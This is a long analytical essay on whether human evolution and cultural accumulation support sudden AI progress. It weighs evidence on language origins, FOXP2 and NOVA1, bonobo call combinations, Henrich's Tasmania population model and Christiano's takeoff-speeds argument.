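Viruses are a poor guide to human brains, so the average could be far off. If it were 1/10, the chance of a large enough mutation would rise to about one in 22,000, which is still small. Nor is there reason to prefer the less likely route, a single mutation, on the grounds that only a species with language could ask how language began, however improbable its origin. A species that acquired language gradually could ask this too.

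The simulation's more serious limit is its assumption that part of the ability brings part of the benefit, which Berwick and Chomsky deny. It therefore refutes their argument that language had too little time to evolve gradually, but adds nothing to what Martins and Boeckx said about the all-or-nothing argument.

### FOXP2 and NOVA1

If one recent mutation made language possible, everyone alive should carry it, and geneticists might hope to find it. For several years, that mutation seemed to be in a gene called FOXP2. People with a damaged copy have severe difficulties with speech, and the human version of its protein differs from the chimpanzee version in two places. In 2002, Enard and colleagues reported signs that the human version had spread through the population within the past 200,000 years. Fisher (2019), in *Human genetics*, writes that FOXP2 became a "poster-child" for the genes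 behind modern humans.

The evidence came from the DNA around the two changes. A mutation that spreads fast carries its neighbouring DNA with it, so most people end up with nearly the same stretch, and the few differences between them are recent and rare. Geneticists measure this with a statistic, *D*, which is negative when there are more rare differences than expected. But population growth or mixing people from populations with different histories can also make *D* negative.

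The first doubt came from ancient DNA, which showed that Neanderthals and Denisovans, their relatives in Asia, had the same two changes in FOXP2, although the ancestors of both had separated from ours perhaps 600,000 years ago. Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018), in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, then repeated the 2002 study's test on 53 complete genomes instead of the original 20 people. With everyone pooled, *D* was −1.305, among the lowest 5% of values across the genome. When the researchers analysed Africans and everyone else separately, the values were −0.57 and −0.66, neither of them unusual, so the original signal of selection had come from the mixture of people in the sample.

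The evidence for a recent selective sweep of FOXP2 in *Homo sapiens* no longer stands, and the test for selection more than 200,000 years ago was inconclusive. TheScienceBreaker's *Overturning the hypothesis for how humans evolved language* makes clear that FOXP2 still matters for speech, but a gene can be necessary for speech without having triggered it.

A newer candidate, NOVA1, does differ between modern humans and Neanderthals. It helps nerve cells edit the RNA copies of genes before making proteins from them. In *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025) found that all but six of 650,058 human sequences had a version that Neanderthals and Denisovans lacked. When they edited mice to carry the human version, the pups' distress calls and the males' courtship calls changed in pitch and pattern, but not in number. Mother mice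 showed no preference between recordings of the edited and ordinary pups.

Tajima and colleagues suggest that this change may have contributed to spoken language. They estimate its advantage at 0.082% and describe one of their other tests for selection as only suggestive. An advantage that small can outweigh chance in a population of 10,000, but it is less than a thousandth of the largest advantage de Boer and colleagues allowed for Merge. The mutation would have taken roughly 560,000 years to spread through such a population, by the formula Yudkowsky uses. These figures would fit a mutation that made one modest contribution among many much better than one that transformed its first carrier.

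Mouse calls are also largely innate, and Chomsky regards control of the voice as peripheral to language. The six exceptions would be a more direct test, because if someone with only the older version spoke normally, that would show the new one is not essential. But the records are anonymous, so nobody knows how these people speak or whether they also carry a copy of the new version.

The genetic evidence against Klein's proposal also limits when Berwick and Chomsky's mutation could have occurred. Tajima and colleagues mostly date the split between the San of southern Africa and other living populations to around 200,000 years ago, so a single mutation shared by both groups should be older than that unless later mixing spread it. An earlier date would reduce this problem, but it would also place the mutation even longer before the burst of art and ornament it is supposed to explain.

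### Combined calls in apes and monkeys

The size of the step to language also depends on where it started. In human language, the meaning of a phrase comes from its parts and the way they combine, a property linguists call compositionality. *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality* (Berthet, 2025) illustrates its two kinds with "blond dancer" and "bad dancer". A blond dancer is both blond and a dancer, so the two meanings add up, but "bad" in "bad dancer" describes only the person's dancing. Researchers had thought that only humans used the second kind, called "nontrivial".

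Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, looked for compositionality in the calls of wild bonobos. According to Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, Berthet made 700 recordings over five months in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and noted about 300 details about each one's context, such as whether the caller was feeding or another group was near. The team used these details to place each call on a map of meaning, where calls from similar situations lie close together, and compared the positions of combined calls with those of their parts. Seven common calls could form 42 ordered pairs of different calls. Four combinations were compositional by this test, three of them nontrivially.

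The New York Times (2025) reports that bonobos combine a high hoot, which they use to get the attention of others far away, with a low hoot, which they make when excited. The combination may be a plea for help. The researchers argue that humans and bonobos inherited compositionality from a common ancestor, and Townsend says in the University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls* that our ancestors were using it extensively at least seven million years ago.

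The situation in which a bonobo calls is an uncertain guide to what the call means. A neuroscientist consulted by Science Media Centre Spain called the evidence "quite indirect and sketchy". Shane Steinert-Threlkeld, a computational linguist, told Scientific American that the combinations might be more like idioms, whose meanings cannot be derived from their parts. The researchers think this unlikely because the meanings of the combinations remain mathematically related to those of the separate calls. Thom Scott-Phillips, a cognitive scientist, suspects that even the chemical signals of bacteria would meet most of the criteria. If so, the method does not identify anything unique to language.

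Also in 2025, Cédric Girard-Buttoz and colleagues reported a similar study of wild chimpanzees in Ivory Coast. They compared the situations in which the animals gave single calls with those in which they gave pairs of calls. Some pairs appeared to add together or narrow the meanings of their two calls, while others occurred in situations that neither call alone would have predicted. But *Utterance evolution*, a review that draws on earlier chimpanzee recordings, says researchers have yet to show how far different sequences convey different meanings.

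Monkeys may do something comparable. *Call combination order and iterations may shift meaning* reports 1,751 vocal utterances by sooty mangabeys. Females often grunted and then twittered while feeding, but twittered and then grunted mostly when being friendly to infants. If order changes meaning in a monkey too, simple call combination is either much older than apes or evolves fairly easily.

None of these results demonstrates Merge. Berthet and colleagues analysed pairs, and Merge depends on using a pair as one part of something larger. *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, an earlier statement of the single-mutation view, goes further and denies that the evolution of communication can explain syntax at all. But if the ape findings hold up, hominins started out already able to combine calls, and the limit on how far they could combine them changed later. This would fit well with Morgan and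 Feldman's idea that human culture is special because it is open-ended.

### An individual ability that needs company

AI Impacts asked whether human success comes more from individual ability or from sharing knowledge, and language involves both. A speaker needs a suitable brain, since a chimpanzee won't learn to speak however much time it spends with people. But a speaker also needs other people to talk to. Deaf children who grow up without a sign language invent gestures, but these stay limited. When schools in Nicaragua brought many such children together from the late 1970s, the children created a full language within a few years, and the younger pupils made its grammar richer.

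This dependence makes the origin of language harder to explain. De Boer and colleagues found that a mutation is far less likely to spread if it helps only when others have it too, because its first carriers gain almost nothing. In a rough calculation with the same kind of model, for a population of 1,500, the mutation has about a 1.5% chance of spreading if its advantage grows from nearly nothing to 100% as it becomes more common. The chance is 49% if the whole advantage is there from the start. But 1.5% is over forty times the chance for a mutation that has no effect, so a mutation with a purely social benefit could still spread.

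Berwick and Chomsky avoid the problem that the first carriers would have had no one to understand them by saying that Merge was useful in private thought. Pinker and Bloom argued instead that the first carriers could have been understood, because they lived among relatives, who often shared their genes, and because listeners can understand more than they can say. Anyone can guess what "skid crash hospital" means without any grammar, so others could have understood a slightly better speaker. A listener who could grasp such strings faster would also have had an advantage.

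The two answers imply different returns to intelligence. If language began as a tool for thought, a lone hominin with Merge was much cleverer than its parents, which is close to the evidence of individual superiority that AI Impacts wanted. If it began as a tool for talking, each brain may have improved only a little while the group gained a great deal. No fossil or genetic evidence yet shows which answer is right.

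### What each origin implies for a discontinuity

If language began with a single mutation, that would be a true discontinuity in one ability, because a child could combine words without limit when its parents could not. With a selective advantage of 100%, the mutation could have spread to most of a small population within a thousand years. But the ability to form sentences of unlimited length is a measure that starts at zero, and AI Impacts would look for a jump in something broader. The archaeological record shows no such jump at the right time, since tool complexity and the African signs of modern behaviour both built up over a much longer period.

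A gradual origin does not rule out a discontinuity, because we can infer little about how long the mutations took from how many there were. By Yudkowsky's formula, a mutation with a 7% advantage spreads through 10,000 people in about 6,600 years. Fifteen such mutations, spreading one after another, would take about 100,000 years, plus the time they took to arise. That is fast compared with six million years of hominin evolution, and it would probably look like a single event in the fossil record. The changes could also have been spread over a million years or more, in which case the only sudden event would have been when people began to add knowledge faster than they lost it.

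The dispute over whether language evolved in one step or many is less decisive than it seems, because in both accounts the gain came from what brains could do with words, not from a sudden increase in brain size. Neither account gives much support to the idea that more hardware alone brings a jump. An advocate of the argument would do better to rely on Yudkowsky's view that better algorithms mattered most.

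### Can the gain come only once?

The argument is hard to extend to AI because a species can acquire language only once. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky worked through this objection as a debate between unnamed opponents.

He starts from a point about groups that AI Impacts later made too. Humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but the more of that difference we attribute to human numbers and communication, the less we can attribute to better individual brains.

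The reply is that communication would be useless without the brains. Yudkowsky's imagined defender says that even if engineers could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, the chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. The chimpanzees that learned to order nine numerals but never went on to multiplication are consistent with this, though hardly proof. If the two factors multiply each other, the result can't be credited to either one alone. But a forecaster can still ask what happens if one grows while the other stays the same.

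The sceptic then points out that speech and writing let thinking accumulate across people and centuries. It follows that the great human gain came from crossing a one-time threshold, and that neither larger brains nor better algorithms will repeat it, but only if no further inventions of that kind exist.

The next reply challenges the condition on the grounds that humans may have barely crossed the threshold. People cannot copy skills from one another, and a physicist's expertise takes decades to acquire and is mostly lost when the physicist dies. Yudkowsky contrasts this with thousands of telepathic Einsteins, or AIs that can copy themselves and exchange thoughts. In his terms, humans might be 1% over the threshold rather than 99%. The percentages are only illustrations, since nobody can measure them, but it is plausible that people lose most of one another's thinking.

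Even so, the sceptic answers, the first 1% may matter most. Yudkowsky imagines a civilisation of 100 million whose success depends on how much thinking it can accumulate in one place, and suggests that going from 0% to 1% accumulation could multiply its returns more than going from 1% to 99%. He gives no formula, but a simple one reproduces his example. Let each person do one unit of thinking and be able to use a share *c* of everyone else's. In a population of *N*, the most that comes together in one mind is

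1 + *c*(*N* − 1)

| Population | Gain from 0% to 1% | Gain from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 times | 90 times |
| 10,000 | 101 times | 98 times |
| 100 million | 1 million times | 99 times |

The sceptic's claim holds for a population of 100 million but not for one of 1,000, which is nearer the size of the groups in which language evolved. Even in the larger population, a further 99-fold gain remains after the first step. The formula treats everyone's thinking as equally new, so it overstates this later gain if people mostly repeat one another's ideas.

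Yudkowsky replies to the sceptic that the example is a poor model of a chain reaction, where impurities absorb neutrons, and that any noise or inefficiency would make its conclusion less clear-cut. For culture, this seems to mean that 1% accumulation may achieve nothing if people forget faster than they learn. His second reply is that improvements beyond the tipping point can also matter enormously. If the band's stock of skills in the earlier example had grown by 4% per generation instead of 2%, it would have become more than 300 million times larger instead of 20,000 times.

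He also argues from history that if speech was the great one-time gain, it is odd that printing and the industrial revolution that followed seem to have brought much larger returns than speech or writing. This is good evidence that large gains remained after language, but weaker evidence that printing caused them. China printed books centuries before Europe did but didn't industrialise first, and three centuries passed between Gutenberg's press and Britain's factories.

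Yudkowsky also considers the argument that humans crossed a threshold of generality, beyond which a mind might be able to think about anything, but he finds it much weaker than the argument from communication. Humans can grasp ideas that chimpanzees cannot represent at all, such as the number thirty-seven. Yet many people try and fail to learn linear algebra. Someone with unlimited time and paper could follow written rules that simulate a great mathematician's brain and still not understand the subject. Being able to carry out any computation in principle therefore doesn't make a mind suited to every kind of idea.

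He concludes that hominins probably did cross qualitative thresholds. He is less willing to believe that such a young species is already 99% of the way over one, and he is "extremely skeptical" that all the big thresholds are in the past. He notes that every gain is one-time in a sense, because nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but inventions have kept coming.

That is a fair reason not to assume that the gains have stopped, but it does not show that the next one will be as large as language. Yudkowsky admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a supposed one-time gain, which limits his side as much as the sceptic's. His examples of what humans lack include expanding onto new hardware, rewriting their own code and running long calculations without error. Ordinary computer programs could do versions of all three in 2013 without being intelligent, so none of them is a threshold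 by itself. They would matter in combination with human-level reasoning, but we would have to study AI systems, not hominin history, to learn whether that combination gives AI a threshold comparable to language.

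## Tasmania and the effect of population size on technology

If human success comes more from shared knowledge than from individual intelligence, people who lose contact with their neighbours should lose technology, even if they are as intelligent as before. Tasmania may be an example, but archaeologists disagree about what happened there.

People had walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia by about 34,000 years ago, across land that now lies under Bass Strait. Rising seas cut the route between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, as the last ice age ended, and eventually left a gap of about 200 kilometres. The Tasmanians apparently had no outside contact for some ten thousand years, until Europeans arrived. British colonists killed or displaced most of them in the nineteenth century. Their descendants still live there, but written descriptions of the traditional way of life come largely from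 the journals of explorers and colonists.

### A shrinking toolkit

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) argued that the Tasmanians lost many useful skills because they were isolated. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. The people across the strait on the Australian mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets, spear-throwers and sewn canoes. The anthropologist Wendell Oswalt compared the tools that 23 foraging peoples used to get food, counting the working parts in each. The Tasmanians tied for last with the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia who also had little contact with the mainland.

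Excavations suggest that the toolkit had once been larger. At Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones, common in older rubbish heaps, had disappeared across the island by about 3,800 years ago. Explorers later found that Tasmanians refused fish with disgust, although fish were plentiful in the surrounding sea.

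Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians had good reasons to give these things up. Seals and seabirds may have been better food than fish in a cold climate, and a coat of grease may have kept out the weather better than clothing. Henrich replies that foragers in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a colder place on similar food, yet they fished with nets and barbed spears, sewed capes and leggings, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process using seven tools. They also outnumbered the Tasmanians by at least two to one and stayed in touch with larger groups to their north.

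### Henrich's model

Henrich's explanation does not require the Tasmanians to have become less intelligent. Suppose *N* people practise a skill such as making nets, and every learner in the next generation tries to copy the best of them. Most learners end up worse than the expert, but a few end up better through luck or a successful experiment. Henrich (2006) later explained that he meant skill to include knowledge. The learners' skill levels follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Let *α* be how far the most common level falls below the expert's, and *β* the spread of the levels.

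The best of *N* people is expected to be *β* ln *N* better than the average person, so learners gain that much by copying the best person instead of an average one. But imperfect copying costs them *α* − 0.577*β* on average. This is less than *α* because the lucky few raise the average. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill per generation:

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

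Average skill neither rises nor falls when

*N* = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

The ratio *α*/*β* measures how hard the skill is to copy. If it is 9, the break-even number of learners is about 4,550, so 4,000 learners slowly lose the skill and 10,000 improve it. These numbers count only people who learn from one another. Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians. He left out children and assumed that men and women learned different skills, which left about 1,000 learners for each skill, or 800 without the elderly.

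| *α*/*β* | Learners needed to keep the skill | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | Gain of 2.5*β* |
| 7 | 620 | Gain of 0.5*β* |
| 9 | 4,550 | Loss of 1.5*β* |
| 10 | 12,400 | Loss of 2.5*β* |

The same population can therefore lose difficult skills while it improves easy ones. This fits Henrich's account of Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared. The model could also explain why lost skills did not return. A gifted Tasmanian might have reinvented the fishing net, but too few people would have learned from that person to preserve the skill.

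Henrich designed the model to show that population size matters, but it also gives individual learning ability a large role. Skill depends on the logarithm of *N*, so doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69*β* per generation. If people copied 10% more accurately, so that *α*/*β* fell from 9 to 8.1, the break-even number would fall from 4,550 to about 1,850. This small improvement in each learner has the same effect as making the population two and a half times as large. A species that copied badly enough to have a ratio of 14 would need about 675,000 learners in contact with one another, more than all the chimpanzees alive today.

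### Do learners copy the best?

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) object in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that there is no good evidence that ancient people learned this way. Many studies of small societies report that children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where learners copied only a parent, or only the most common behaviour, larger populations were no more skilled than smaller ones.

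Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that people usually learn from their parents first and from more skilled people later. Aka foragers in Central Africa told researchers that their parents had taught them most skills, but young Aka men also learn from great elephant hunters. Henrich's original paper had allowed for a mix of the two. If a share *p* of learning comes from the best person and the rest from parents, the rate of change is multiplied by *p* but the break-even number stays the same.

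That version assumes that copying from parents causes no loss of skill on average. The conclusion also holds under the harsher assumption that people copy their parents as badly as they copy experts, because those who copy the best person can still maintain the highest level of skill as long as there are enough of them. When half the learners copy the best person, the population needs about twice as many learners as before. The simulations in which people copy only their parents are a special case where nobody learns from a better example.

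The result depends more on how complexity is defined than on the shape of the distribution. According to *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), an ordinary bell curve gives a similar result, with a somewhat lower risk of loss. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found that population plays a much smaller role if complexity means how much a technology's parts depend on one another rather than how hard it is to copy. Henrich and colleagues point out that population still has an effect in this model when learners copy the best.

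Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that a loss of skill would make people abandon a tool. If a community that used to catch 100 fish a day with nets can now catch only 90, it may practise more, trade more or accept the smaller catch rather than switch to hand lines. Henrich and colleagues reply that some losses are all or nothing, because someone who forgets how to make a bowstring has no use for the rest of the bow. Both kinds of loss are plausible, so we would need to know which skills a people lost to decide whether the model applies.

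### What did the Tasmanians lose?

According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefacts that the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. A bone point was simple to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters, shell necklaces and bark canoes, all of which were harder to make. If a falling population had forced them to drop difficult skills, they should have stopped making baskets before bone points.

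Henrich's longer list mixes tools the Tasmanians lost with tools they may never have had. People on the mainland could have invented some of their tools after the sea rose, in which case the Tasmanians did not forget those. Henrich replies that never developing such useful tools would be just as puzzling. But isolation alone could explain it, since nobody could bring the inventions across the strait. Henrich also acknowledges a proposal that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, and he rejects the old claim that Tasmanians could not make fire because he considers it uncertain at best.

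Henrich calls the Tasmanians' boats crude, while Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy. In their reply, Henrich and colleagues argue that bone tools should be judged as part of a larger set of equipment. Henrich had suggested in 2004 that some were used to sew warm clothes, so the simple points could have been part of a more demanding craft. Henrich and colleagues left the rest of the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and wrote that little in the theory depends on this one case. They are right about that, but Tasmania is still not a clear example of the theory. Excavations support the loss of bone tools and perhaps of fishing, but they do not support a general decline.

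A better-recorded loss occurred among the Inuit of north-west Greenland. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable people in a group of a few hundred. The survivors had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears, and did not reinvent them in the roughly forty years before Inuit from the Baffin Island region arrived in the 1860s and showed them how. Changes in sea ice may also have made kayaks less useful for a time. But the group's brains did not change when it lost or regained these skills, so individual intelligence cannot explain either event.

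### Pacific islands and American foragers

If the model is right in general, larger populations should have more complex technology. The anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010) by comparing the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact. They scored each tool by its number of parts, according to the science writer Matt Ridley. A stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one, and a baited crab trap as 16. Their data also include whether each society had a high or low rate of contact with other islands, according to the software reference site RDocumentation.

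Larger societies had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had little contact with other islands, so borrowing from neighbours cannot explain its rich toolkit. But Hawaii had 250 times Malekula's population and only about five and a half times as many kinds of tool. A relationship this weak is roughly what one would expect if technology depends on the logarithm of population.

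Ten societies are a small sample, and larger societies differ from smaller ones in other ways. Vaesen and colleagues note that larger societies have more specialists, who can spend years on one craft. Specialists could make better canoes even if fewer people were learning to build them. Better technology can also cause population growth by feeding more people. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) describes a feedback in which population and technology each increase the other. A correlation between the two cannot show which came first.

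The anthropologist Dwight Read, the model's most persistent critic, argues in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) that neither the Tasmanian nor the Pacific data support it. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) says the data on hunter-gatherers instead support a "risk hypothesis", which relates the number of parts in a tool to how efficiently it works. Efficiency matters most where a failed hunt can mean starvation, so Arctic hunters would need elaborate harpoons even if their population were small.

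Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size against at least one other explanation for the complexity of technology. Two studies, both of people who produced food, found a link with population size. The other six found no such link after accounting for other factors, and four of those six found a link only with environmental risk.

Henrich and colleagues object that several of the six studies used much the same data and that one contained no test at all. Their main objection is that the studies counted the wrong people. The relevant number is how many people share knowledge, and many of the North American groups in these studies traded, intermarried and used the same shell money. The population figures were also unreliable. The source behind most of the negative results agreed with a careful earlier review on only one of 15 Californian peoples. It listed 360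 North Foothills Yokuts, while the review listed 3,900.

This is a good reason not to count six results as six refutations. But it also makes the theory hard to test, because one can blame any failed prediction on a miscount of the learners. The island study has less of this problem, because the sea limits contact and Kline and Boyd recorded how much contact there was. Nobody has yet measured the relevant population among foragers on the continents well enough to test the theory there.

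### Group size in the laboratory

Experimenters can at least control how many people learn from one another. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues showed groups of two to sixteen players how to make two virtual tools, a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. The net was worth more but was easier to get wrong. Larger groups made better tools, while smaller groups were much more likely to give up the net and keep only the arrowhead, the loss Henrich's model predicts.

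Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues found a similar benefit with knot-tying and image editing. According to the review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, they compared chains in which each newcomer learned from one person with chains in which newcomers could learn from five, and skill accumulated much better with five.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*. They had 543 students make paper planes, mostly in chains of eight generations. Students who inspected one plane from the previous generation improved on it, and by the end their planes flew 1.21 metres further than those of the first generation. Students who had to inspect two or four planes did not improve significantly, even though the best plane in a larger set was usually better.

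The results may differ because players in the earlier experiments could more easily ignore bad examples. They saw one another's scores and could choose to copy the most successful person. Fay and colleagues made their students look at every plane, and those who saw more planes copied them less accurately. The researchers suggest that too many examples overloaded the students' memory. If so, a larger population would help only if learners can tell who is worth copying. They can easily judge hunters by how much meat they bring back, but judging healers is harder because nobody knows which patients would have recovered anyway.

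Students who each made eight planes alone improved by 1.38 metres and did about as well as the chains that copied one plane. They had more practice than anyone in the chains, so the comparison is biased against social learning, but their improvement shows that the task did not require culture. All these experiments used small groups for short periods. They show that group size can affect skill, but not how much it did so over thousands of years.

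Henrich and colleagues report a study closer to ordinary life, in which Adrian Bell estimated *α* and *β* from the results of women weavers in Tonga who were learning an unfamiliar technique. The skill could quite plausibly be lost if the teachers were not good enough. Tongans had in fact lost this technique after European contact and had to begin reconstructing it from a worn museum specimen.

### Explorers who starved

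In 1861, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, on their way back from crossing the continent. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. After relations broke down, the explorers gathered and ground nardoo themselves but grew weaker however much they ate. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers had probably left out steps in the Yandruwandha's method of preparing it. Burke and Wills died, but King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party arrived.

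In 1846, ice trapped the two ships of Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition near King William Island. All 129 men died, though Inuit had raised families in the region for centuries. Half a century later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island. He learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and his crew stayed healthy.

The people in these cases were similarly intelligent, so the cases are good evidence that local knowledge made the difference. The explorers were also experienced and had strong reasons to think hard. But the comparison is imperfect, because more than a hundred of Franklin's men were alive when they left their ships, many probably ill, and the land could hardly have fed so many even if they had been expert hunters.

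The explorers' deaths do not show that intelligence matters little, because learning from others also takes intelligence. King could understand what the Yandruwandha offered him and fit into their camp, and Amundsen could learn to build a snow house. A chimpanzee with the same teachers would have done neither. Researchers taught Kanzi, a bonobo who had grown up among people, to strike sharp flakes from stone, but his work remained cruder than early hominin stone tools. A test of how much intelligence matters would have to vary intelligence while keeping teaching the same, whereas in the stories of lost explorers teaching varies and intelligence stays the same.

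### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

Steven Pinker defended the importance of individual reasoning in "The cognitive niche" (2010). Plants and animals protect themselves with poisons, shells and speed, which evolve slowly. A person who understands cause and effect can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within one lifetime, before the prey can evolve a defence. Hunters in the Kalahari use this kind of reasoning to infer from a few tracks where a wounded antelope will go. Pinker also argued that intelligence, language and cooperation evolved together, because knowledge is worth more to someone who can trade it, and the giver still has it afterwards.

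Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich replied a year later in "The cultural niche". They agreed that humans reason better than other animals but argued that no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in the Arctic. In their view, people adapted to so many places mainly by copying successful neighbours and keeping accidental improvements, often without knowing why the improvements worked. On Yasawa Island in Fiji, for example, pregnant women avoid several of the fish most likely to carry a dangerous toxin. When Joseph and Natalie Henrich asked them why, many gave explanations that had nothing to do with the toxin.

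Both accounts need reasoning and culture, so evidence that reasoning or culture matters does little to decide between them. They differ over where good designs come from. On Pinker's account, people usually improve a tool because they understand it, whereas on Boyd, Richerson and Henrich's, the tool can improve even while its users' understanding stays poor.

Derex and others tested this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a track at a speed that depended on the positions of four weights. Each participant in a chain saw the previous person's last attempts. The wheels became faster along the chain, but later participants understood the physics no better than earlier ones. However, a wheel with four movable weights leaves little room for insight. Many technologies, such as sewn canoes, have far more ways to fail, and trial and error alone would be a slow way to develop them.

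In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) used a game with people and simple learning programs. They found that reasoning was important for producing innovations, but groups made more complex objects than any isolated individual could in the same time. Groups did best when they were large and only partly connected. Partial contact may help because separate groups can explore different designs before combining them.

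### Brains and culture that drive each other

In 2018, Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues proposed the cultural brain hypothesis, which holds that brains grew because larger ones let animals store and use more knowledge, whether discovered alone or learned from others. They simulated populations whose members inherited a brain size and a tendency to learn from others or alone. Larger brains had disadvantages but could hold more knowledge, which helped individuals survive and allowed them to live in larger groups. Larger groups gave their members more knowledge to copy, which made a larger brain worth having despite its disadvantages.

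In most of the simulations this process stopped, because the drawbacks of more brain tissue outweighed the benefits of what there was to learn. It continued only under a narrow set of conditions. Individuals had to copy accurately and be inventive enough to produce something worth copying, and the environment had to reward additional knowledge. It also helped if most of the offspring did not come from just a few individuals. When these conditions held, brains, groups and knowledge grew together.

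The simulations show only that such a feedback could have occurred in hominins. Primates with larger brains tend to live in larger groups and have longer childhoods, which fits the hypothesis, but other explanations of brain size predict the same pattern. The hypothesis also has to explain why human brains stopped growing while knowledge kept increasing. Its supporters suggest that childbirth limited brain size, and that people then divided knowledge among specialists instead of each person storing more of it.

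If the hypothesis is right, better individual brains would be a result of culture as well as a cause of it, so it is partly a mistake to ask whether individuals or groups explain human success. A large gap in reasoning ability between adult humans and adult chimpanzees would not count against the importance of culture, because culture might have created the conditions in which selection favoured that ability.

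### Dividing the credit

Even without feedback, it would be hard to say how much individual ability and shared knowledge each contributed, because their effects seem to multiply. Each one's share then depends on the method used to divide the credit.

Suppose that an ape has an ability of 1 and a stock of knowledge of 1, a human has an ability of 3 and a stock of 1,000, and achievement is the product of the two. The ape then achieves 1 and the human 3,000. If ability increases first, it adds 2 and knowledge then adds 2,997, so ability gets less than 0.1% of the credit. If knowledge increases first, it adds 999 and ability then adds 2,000, so ability gets about 67%. Averaging the two shares gives ability about a third. Measuring the increases in doublings, which is natural for quantities that multiply, gives it about 14%.

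The numbers are invented, but better measurements would still leave us to choose between these methods. Saying that culture explains 80% of human success therefore means little without a rule for dividing the credit. It is better to ask what happens when one factor changes and the other stays fixed. In this example, tripling ability triples achievement at any level of knowledge, but the absolute gain is a thousand times larger for someone with the larger stock of knowledge.

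Henrich's formula can be used to ask the same kind of question without dividing credit between population size and copying accuracy. A small change in either can have a lasting effect. At an *α*/*β* of 9, a community of 4,000 learners is losing its skill. Its technology could start to accumulate instead if contact with a neighbouring group raised the number to 5,000, or if each person copied about 2% more accurately. An archaeologist who found only the tools could not tell which of these had happened.

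## Whether evolution was selecting for what humans value

The short time between the last ancestor we share with chimpanzees and the first spacecraft may reflect a late start to selection for technological ability, rather than a sudden rise in the returns to intelligence near the human level. AI Impacts gave this as its first reason for doubting the argument from human evolution to sudden progress in AI. Christiano (2018) gives the fullest version of this objection in *Takeoff speeds*, an essay which argues that AI will transform the economy before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful system. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an early response, describes human evolution as the usual evidence for discontinuous progress in AI, so a good reply to the evolutionary argument would remove much of the case for such progress.

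Christiano predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He calls this view "slow takeoff", but doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times today's rate.

### What selection rewarded in chimpanzees

A chimpanzee has to find food, avoid injury, keep its place in the group and raise offspring. Very little of this depends on designing technology, doing science or adding to shared knowledge. Christiano grants that there is some overlap, since otherwise selection would never have produced humans. But he thinks the overlap is small enough that a few simple changes that selection had not strongly favoured might make a chimpanzee much better at technology, science and building shared knowledge.

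Selection can also quickly come to favour a skill that previously hardly affected survival, when an animal's body, diet or companions change. Christiano sees no equivalent in AI research as a whole, because developers always want useful systems. He accepts that something similar often happens within a single AI system during training.

One could object that selection always favours the same thing, surviving offspring, and that humans have been extremely successful by that measure. Christiano replies that selection cannot favour a trait now for the help it will give an animal's distant descendants. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. Someone who passes on knowledge, for example, may gain almost nothing from it.

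As an invented example, suppose that teaching someone to crack nuts lowers the teacher's fitness by 1 unit and raises the learner's by 10. If 30 others learn, they gain 300 units in total. Biologists weight a benefit to a relative by how closely related the two are, so the learner's 10 units count as 5 for the teacher's child, 1.25 for a first cousin, and 0 for someone unrelated. Selection would favour teaching one's children and barely favour teaching cousins. Most of the possible gain to the group would have no effect on whether teaching evolved.

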